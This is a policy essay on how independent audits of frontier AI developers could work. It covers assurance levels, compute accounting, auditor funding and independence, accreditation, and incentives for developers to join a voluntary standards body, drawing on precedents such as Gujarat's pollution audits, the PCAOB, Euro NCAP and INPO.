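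In January 2026, most evaluators still had only black-box access, usually for no more than a few weeks. Developers sometimes changed the model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Europe's Code of Practice calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This helps small auditors, for whom the computing bill alone can be too high.

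### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to head policy research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a think tank whose goal is to make audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an audit firm.

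The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, their written reasoning, some documents and key staff | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice, and anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
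| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access, full safety cases, incident records, samples of training logs and interviews across the company | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Faults outside the sample and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
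| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a company with great resources | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the last one looks low for several teams with permanent access. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

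The main obstacle to the higher levels is that an auditor has to know the company isn't hiding anything important. This is hard because an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Secret training runs leave more evidence because they need many chips. With compute accounting, the auditor compares the work the chips could have done with the work the company has documented.

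Even a small gap in these accounts could hide a large training run. A developer that runs 100,000 chips all year uses 876 million chip-hours. If it can document 97% of them, and each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 3% is enough for a training run of nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European threshold. To rule out a secret run at that threshold, the developer would have to account for more than 99% of its chip time.

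The need for continuous monitoring is another obstacle, because a company can switch off a safety filter in seconds. Auditors also need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Under AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, so the highest levels need a new payment system as well as new technology.

Nobody has measured how many faults an audit at each level would catch. A standards body could test this by having a few developers plant harmless faults, such as false log entries, and counting how many the auditors find at each level. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work if audits became common.

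### Secure access and legal protection

A company that shows its secrets to an auditor may lose them to thieves, or to a rival that uses the same auditor. The simplest precautions are to vet the auditors, have them work at the developer's offices and divide the sensitive material so that no one sees all of it. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

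Auditors sometimes use laptops that the developer issues and monitors. This protects documents, but it could let the developer watch the tests, so secret test questions should stay on machines that the developer can't read. The secure enclaves discussed earlier could protect both sides. OpenMined has tried its PySyft software in enclaves with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but these proofs still take too much computing for routine use on frontier models.

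Independent testers could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit for checking whether a developer notices misuse. A researcher might test this by dividing a harmful job among several ordinary accounts, which would break the terms of service. Special access would defeat the purpose, because the developer would know who was testing.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes one for people who test in good faith under published rules, responsibly report what they find and don't misuse sensitive data. Testers would have to show that they met these conditions, and a person who committed an unrelated crime would get no protection. Developers can make this promise in their own terms without waiting for a law.

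Auditors under contract also need some protection, because a developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Fearing such a lawsuit, a small audit firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. But complete immunity would give auditors less reason to be careful. NTIA thought independent evaluation might depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability while protecting others from it. A sensible rule would protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over honest findings, but let customers sue an auditor if they relied on a reckless or dishonest report.

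### When the company picks its own auditor

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture the first "embedded evaluator" of its frontier models. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attacking new models, testing safeguards and looking for signs of misalignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. No standard yet defines what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

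Embedded evaluators get far better information than they would from a three-week visit. The US nuclear regulator also keeps inspectors at power plants permanently, but the government employs them and rotates each one out after at most seven years. Anthropic, by contrast, can choose not to renew Accenture's contract. That conflict of interest remains, though Anthropic deserves credit for admitting it.

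The common cap on the share of an audit firm's income that may come from one client, typically 10% or 15%, wouldn't help here. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. A small non-profit with only three developers as clients would exceed the cap, although it might be more independent in practice.

In 2000, the year before it collapsed after hiding its debts, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. These fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who looked after Enron. A rule for AI auditors should therefore cover how much the firm, the local office and the lead auditor's pay each depend on one client. It should also stop a firm from auditing controls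 that it helped design.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay their own private environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

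Researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system. Under that system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

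Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

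Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports became more truthful only under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

The lesson applies well to repeatable AI tests, because an auditor can retest a stored model more easily than a chimney whose smoke changes from day to day. It applies less well to judgements about safety culture, where two honest auditors may disagree. The plants also had reason to fear a truthful report because the regulator could fine or close them. A voluntary AI body would have no such power.

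### Financial audits after Enron

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. The SEC appoints its members, and public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. The same law banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required firms to replace the partner in charge of each company's audit every five years.

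Audits seem to have improved, though simply comparing audits before and after the law can't separate the effect of the inspections from that of its other changes. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market. Those who left tended to be worse than those who stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail.

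Foreign auditors provide a better comparison because some countries refused to let the American inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors who could be inspected reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls, and warned that companies might fail, more often than auditors who could not. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit figures once its auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

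Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. The board found too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem, since inspectors often pick risky audits, and an audit with too little evidence may still reach the right answer. But the rates are high after two decades of inspections.

Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million fine in 2019. An AI standards body should guard its list of planned inspections as carefully as its test questions, and make inspectors wait before they join a firm they have inspected.

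### Comparing the remedies

Suppose an auditor gains B from a falsely favourable report, usually in future fees, and would lose L if anyone caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, honesty pays when

pL > B

If a lenient report would win an auditor $2 million in future work and re-checks catch 20% of false reports, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter false reporting. Many AI auditors don't have $10 million to lose, so the threat of damages can't deter them enough. Neutral assignment reduces the penalty needed because auditors who can't win more work by being lenient gain almost nothing from a false report. Inspection also reduces it by raising the chance that a false report is caught.

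| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random or neutral assignment | Strong in Gujarat, as part of a package | There may be few qualified auditors without conflicts |
| Pooled fees | Part of the same package | Developers may press for a smaller levy |
| Rotation of audit firms | Mixed | A new auditor takes months to learn how the company works |
| Liability | Makes careless work costly, but depends on successful lawsuits | A small auditor can't pay for a large disaster |
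| Inspection of auditors | Good in finance, and part of the Gujarat package | Inspectors may leak their plans or reward tidy paperwork |
| Compulsory insurance | Little evidence from frontier AI | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |

Italy required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. A 2015 study by Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Three years is a long time in AI, and an auditor who had to leave just after learning how a developer worked would be of little use for multi-year AAL-3 oversight.

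AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals in which developers choose and pay their own licensed verifiers, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a risky company safe would lose its own money, so it should want an accurate audit. This is a good argument for accidents that an insurer can pay for, such as an agent deleting a hospital's files. It is weaker for a pandemic, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether damage above that limit is $10 billion or $1 trillion. Insurers also have almost no past cases to base prices on, and some have started to exclude AI from their policies.

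The most complete remedy is the independent clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed on September 28, 2026. The memo, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, points out that carmakers don't certify their own crash tests and drug companies don't approve their own drugs. AI companies, in contrast, test their own models or select the outsiders who do. The memo has four recommendations:

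- A federal clearinghouse would be set up, with direct government oversight of AI audit firms.
- Auditors would need formal accreditation against clear minimum standards.
- Fees from developers that opt in would provide steady funding, including for new audit firms.
- The clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers and auditors couldn't choose each other.

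This design closely resembles the Gujarat system, except that it doesn't emphasise repeat checks, which the clearinghouse should add. The design's weakest feature is the opt-in fee, because a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, or leave after receiving one. The multi-year commitments discussed earlier would help, especially if developers paid in advance. A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure over which auditor examines which company. It can reduce this risk by drawing names in public from all qualified auditors without a conflict of interest.

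A private fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund run by an independent organisation, partly because competitors who pool their money may otherwise break antitrust law. Assessors would need strong security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. They would also follow the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people check important work.

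A small levy on developers could cover the cost of audits. If ten developers each had two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, the bill would be $20 million. A levy of 0.1% on their combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million, leaving $30 million for harder audits and for repeating part of the work. The clearinghouse could assign each developer an auditor for a single three-year term, which would give the auditor time to learn how the company works but no prospect of renewal.

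### Accreditation and its standards

A clearinghouse needs to know which auditors are qualified to enter the draw. Most industries use a chain of standards for this from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, apply these standards and must themselves meet ISO/IEC 17011.

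| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Test laboratories | The laboratory uses sound methods and reports how uncertain its results are |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors are competent and impartial when they examine a data centre or a safeguard |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Organisations that certify how companies are managed | The certifier has qualified staff and controls its conflicts of interest |
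| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier's staff also understand AI |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. A certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and reducing risks, but not that any of its models is safe.

Laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 also take part in proficiency tests, where an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. An AI standards body could send several laboratories the same small model with a hidden backdoor. If four of five found the backdoor, the fifth would need more training before it tested a frontier model.

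Accreditation is less useful for tests that nobody has a sound method for, such as whether a model would deceive its developer. The accreditation body should therefore approve laboratories for particular tests, such as attacks on a simulated network, rather than for "AI safety" in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, and would let unaccredited people do limited technical work under a qualified lead auditor.

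Some calls for accreditation come from firms that would profit from it. Avani Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what counts as independent. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN asks for similar rules in his commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), partly so that careful auditors don't lose business to careless ones. They are right that these rules are missing, but strict and expensive entry rules would also protect established firms from competition, and could exclude a small research group that understands frontier models better than accountants do.

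AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) already sell a joint product. It combines an accountant's examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It could help a company buying a customer-service agent, but it isn't an audit of a frontier developer. AIUC also funds AVERI, though no single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

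Auditors have only begun to write rules for evaluating frontier AI. Several evaluation groups, including AVERI and METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and disclosure. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one. UKAS and the testing industry's trade association have set up a consortium to work out how existing quality systems should apply to AI, and the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined it.

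### Whether enough auditors exist

According to the best available estimate, from January 2026, only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a developer can't hire a government institute as its auditor. In 2024, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* had already cited a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the supply, and called for more investment in training.

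There are probably enough specialists for moderate audits of the leading developers. If a specialist costs about $330,000 a year, including overheads, a $1 million audit pays for about three people for a year, so ten such audits would need 30. An AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year would need about 15 people, so auditing ten developers would take 150, which could be half the field. The same people are also needed to evaluate new models, and no one person knows hacking, virology and corporate governance.

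Conflicts of interest shrink the pool of auditors further because many experts own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other specialists contribute if they disclose their shares. This compromise is reasonable for specialists doing a narrow technical task, but not for anyone writing the audit's conclusion.

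Demand for outside audits is growing quickly. Illinois has passed the first law requiring annual outside audits of large AI models, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, and the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors have until the end of December. If demand grows faster than the number of competent auditors, shallow audits will be the easiest way to meet deadlines. Europe's Code of Practice partly allows for the shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if the developer can find a qualified evaluator. This is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow.

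Large firms such as Accenture can supply people who know how to check security and internal controls, and the specialist groups can supply people who know how models fail. A lead auditor should be responsible for the whole report so that no part of the audit is missed. Universities are the largest untapped source of auditors, because many doctoral students already have the technical skills and could use the income. A clearinghouse could use the levy to pay for their training and start them on repeat checks, where they redo a more experienced auditor's work and any disagreement is easy to investigate.

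## Why would developers take part before they have to?

A voluntary standards body can examine only the developers that agree to take part. Those developers take on a definite burden, but rivals that stay out share much of the benefit.

### What joining costs and what it brings

The most obvious drawback is delay. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays a report that the White House framework would hold submitted models in high-security environments and limit their use by the developer's own staff. This would reduce the dangers of internal use, but a lab that relies on its newest model to write code could lose up to 30 days of that work as well as 30 days of sales.

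Joining also exposes secrets, because evaluators learn what an unreleased model can do. If that information leaked, rivals would know how far ahead or behind the developer is. A bad result can delay a launch and frighten customers. It can also help people who later sue, because the developer can't claim it didn't know about a danger described in a report it has read.

Developers that join early may learn of faults from outside specialists before criminals find them, as OpenAI did from SecureBio. They can also influence the rules while the rules are still new, and may be less likely to face a sudden freeze like Anthropic's in June. But developers that refuse to join may also gain public trust, because people who hear that outsiders check AI models may feel better about all of them.

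### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms decide separately whether to join. Each firm that joins pays 4 and creates public trust worth 3 to each firm. The table shows each firm's net gain or loss.

| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| Firm A stays out | A gets 3, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If B joins, A gets 2 by joining and 3 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −1 by joining and 0 by staying out. Either way, A does better by staying out, and so does B. So both stay out and get nothing, though each would gain 2 if both joined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

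Now suppose each firm that joins gets a private reward, r, that the other firm doesn't share. Joining then pays 2 + r instead of 3 if the other firm joins, and r − 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Joining is the best choice in both cases when

r > 1

The reward only has to cover the part of the cost of 4 that the firm's own share of the trust doesn't cover. A penalty of more than 1 for staying out would work equally well, and so would a review that cost less than 3.

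Firms that face the same choice at every release can also each promise to join for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise gets 3 once and then nothing, while a firm that keeps it gets 2 every time. If a firm values the next round's profit at a fraction δ (delta) of this round's, keeping the promise is worth 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least 1/3. Most businesses care that much about the future. But each firm must be able to see whether the other is really taking part, and a lab that expects its next model to win the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

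### Rewards for joining

A public rating is the easiest reward to set up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade developers twice a year. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time, so they seem to care about their grades. But a rating can be unfair if its criteria are. One of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. A standards body should rate only practices that it can check.

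Hassabis is relying on the prestige of a "Frontier" label to attract developers. But a developer would earn the label by building a powerful model, before anyone knew whether the model was safe. The body could instead reserve the label for developers that complete a review, though the label would then carry no more prestige than the body itself.

Governments can reward developers that take part with contracts as well as praise. American agencies already buy cloud computing mainly from providers with a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, and they could favour AI developers that had joined the standards body. However, the reward may be too small for the largest labs. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and Anthropic later gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Officials can also attach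 political conditions to purchases. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of ideological neutrality.

Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to developers, but it is also riskier to offer. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-licensed private organisations certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Critics feared that an injured person could lose in court because a lenient certifier had approved the model. The more the protection is worth, the more a developer gains by finding the most lenient certifier. If a legislature offers protection at all, it should let the injured person challenge the quality of the audit, and withdraw the protection from any developer that hid evidence.

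Insurers could reward audits without a new law. Miles Brundage of the audit think tank AVERI expects that business-interruption insurers may require independent evaluations before covering customers that rely heavily on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He also thinks large customers might demand audits before buying. Like compulsory insurance, this pressure would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

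A standards body could offer faster approval to developers that join early, much as American customs does for importers. Since 2001, importers that voluntarily tighten their security under a customs programme called C-TPAT have been able to expect fewer inspections, but Congress's auditors found in 2017 that faulty data made it impossible to tell whether members were getting the promised benefits. The idea has a more basic weakness in AI, because faster approval is no reward to a developer that doesn't need approval. It could give developers a reason to join only if they expected a compulsory review later and the body promised to count their earlier results.

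A threat of regulation penalizes staying out only if the law would fall mainly on firms that stay out. If enough firms join to persuade Congress to drop a bill, the others escape it too, and the two-firm problem returns. Firms must also believe the threat. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in further. But its own draft order had by then stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, so a company could reasonably conclude that lobbying was cheaper than joining.

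When a voluntary programme has no penalties, members can benefit from its reputation without meeting its requirements, as happened in the chemical industry. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

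### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing their models, protecting the weights and reporting what the models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

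OpenAI met 83.3% of the indicators, Apple met 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would get zero. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking partly because those that make no images or audio got the points automatically. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises.

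Even so, the results fit the two-firm example. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which benefits a company much less.

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Twenty eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks with danger thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026.

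Publishing a safety framework isn't enough either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry. A more serious problem is that the frameworks were often worded too vaguely to tell whether a company had kept its promises.

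In the latest AI Safety Index, the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute that publishes the index isn't neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But anyone can check the finding about the pledges by comparing the old and new versions.

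Some companies now say they would pause only if their competitors did too. That condition is understandable, since in the two-firm example a firm that joins alone loses 1 and gives its rival 3. But the promise is nearly worthless until someone decides what would trigger a pause, checks that everyone has stopped and says when they may start again. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals leave all of this undefined. A standards body could do all three, so companies that mean what they say would have a reason to want one.

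### Crash ratings

Euro NCAP, which began publishing crash ratings of new cars in 1997, shows that ratings can change how companies design their products without a law. Carmakers complained at first that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later. After the Rover 100 received one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Carmakers now design cars to do well in the tests, and large buyers reinforce the effect. Since 2011, for example, Australia's government has generally bought only passenger cars with five stars from a sister programme.

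The ratings also correlate with safety in real crashes. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied Swedish collisions between two cars and reported in 2002 that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, measured by serious and fatal injuries, but found no such link for minor injuries. This is good evidence that the test measures something useful, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement carmakers would have made anyway. The incentive to score well also has limits, since Dacia's Spring, a cheap electric car, got one star in 2021 and still sold well.

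A standards body couldn't copy two features of Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's consent, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. More importantly, Euro NCAP's ratings matter to car buyers because they want to survive a crash. A company that buys an AI model gets little direct benefit when the model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and may prefer a model that refuses less.

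Euro NCAP had a similar problem with pedestrian protection. From 1997 it tested how badly cars would injure pedestrians but reported the result separately, and carmakers improved pedestrian protection much more slowly than protection for people inside the car. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection count towards a car's overall star rating. Pedestrian scores improved, though European law was also getting stricter. An AI rating should likewise combine reliability, which customers want, and protection for everyone else in one grade. A very good score on one should not make up for a failure on the other.

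### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with the rest. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

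Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the early 1990s, called the companies "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a self-interested reason to care how the others behaved.

Peer pressure had its limits, though. Philadelphia Electric disregarded INPO's repeated criticism of its Peach Bottom plant for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. The company took INPO's warnings much more seriously once the regulator had acted.

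American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO wasn't solely responsible, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Competition also helped. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners to a 10% improvement in operating performance.

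The AI industry differs from the nuclear industry in competition and enforcement. In 1979 most nuclear companies had local monopolies and could pass their costs on to customers, so they lost little by teaching each other. AI labs compete for the same customers and engineers. An AI disaster might turn the public against every lab, but the hack of Hugging Face didn't stop OpenAI, let alone its rivals, from releasing new models. And no American agency yet has a nuclear regulator's clear power to shut down a dangerous developer. Without such a regulator, a body that copied INPO's private meetings would lose most of what made them effective. It should also publish its grades, since it couldn't rely on an agency to act on secret ones.

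### Developers with little to gain

The same reward won't persuade every developer. The maker of a freely downloadable model can't repair or withdraw it after release, so it needs to do more testing beforehand. Suppose joining therefore costs this developer 6 instead of 4. If its share of the trust is still 3, it needs a reward of more than 3. Its share may be smaller, since much of the credit for a downloadable model goes to the companies that build products on it.

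At present these developers may not be invited to take part. Nolan reports that the White House framework appears to leave out open-weight (downloadable) models. Some people think this helps companies that are catching up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will choose closed models that seem to have government approval. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on the customer. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are also not expected in the first round of evaluations under the labs' own plan.

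The standards body can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as Euro NCAP does with cars. Once a developer has published the weights, evaluators can download the model, test it, and publish the result beside those of members. This is too late to prevent a dangerous release, but it can warn the cloud companies that host the model. A developer would then have some reason to submit its next model early and fix any problems in private.

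It also reaches foreign firms, which few of the other rewards do. American purchasing rules matter little to a Chinese laboratory with no hope of selling to the Pentagon, and protection from American lawsuits matters only to a company that Americans can sue. Yet the models that worry Washington most include downloadable ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Altman's proposed forum would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That could work on a company that needs American technology or customers, but would have much less influence on one with its own models and a large home market. Whether a foreign developer could use a certificate at home depends on its own government.

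### When rivals agree on safety rules

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition. An agreement on how to measure a model's hacking ability is unlikely to cause much trouble, but agreeing to release models more slowly is far riskier, even if the reason is safety.

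On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreed slowdown would give paying customers less for their money, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement rather than expressing similar views in public.

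The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

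Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, so a safety motive alone won't protect the labs.

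The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. A letter would be useful to a new standards body, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. A 2004 law further protects standards organisations, though not the companies that take part in them. If an organisation notifies the government and follows open, balanced procedures, courts must weigh the overall effects of its standard-setting, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages.

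This legal risk is a good reason to attract developers with private rewards, such as government contracts, that don't depend on promises from their rivals. A developer that says it will slow down only if the others do is proposing the kind of agreement that the subscribers are suing over. The standards body should let members comment on tests and reporting formats, but keep their prices and launch dates out of its meetings and offer testing to non-members on the same terms. It should also tell each developer separately if a model needs more time. If the danger ever justified an industry-wide slowdown, as Hassabis envisages, a government with the legal power to order it should do so, rather than the labs deciding by vote.

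## How could voluntary testing become a legal requirement?

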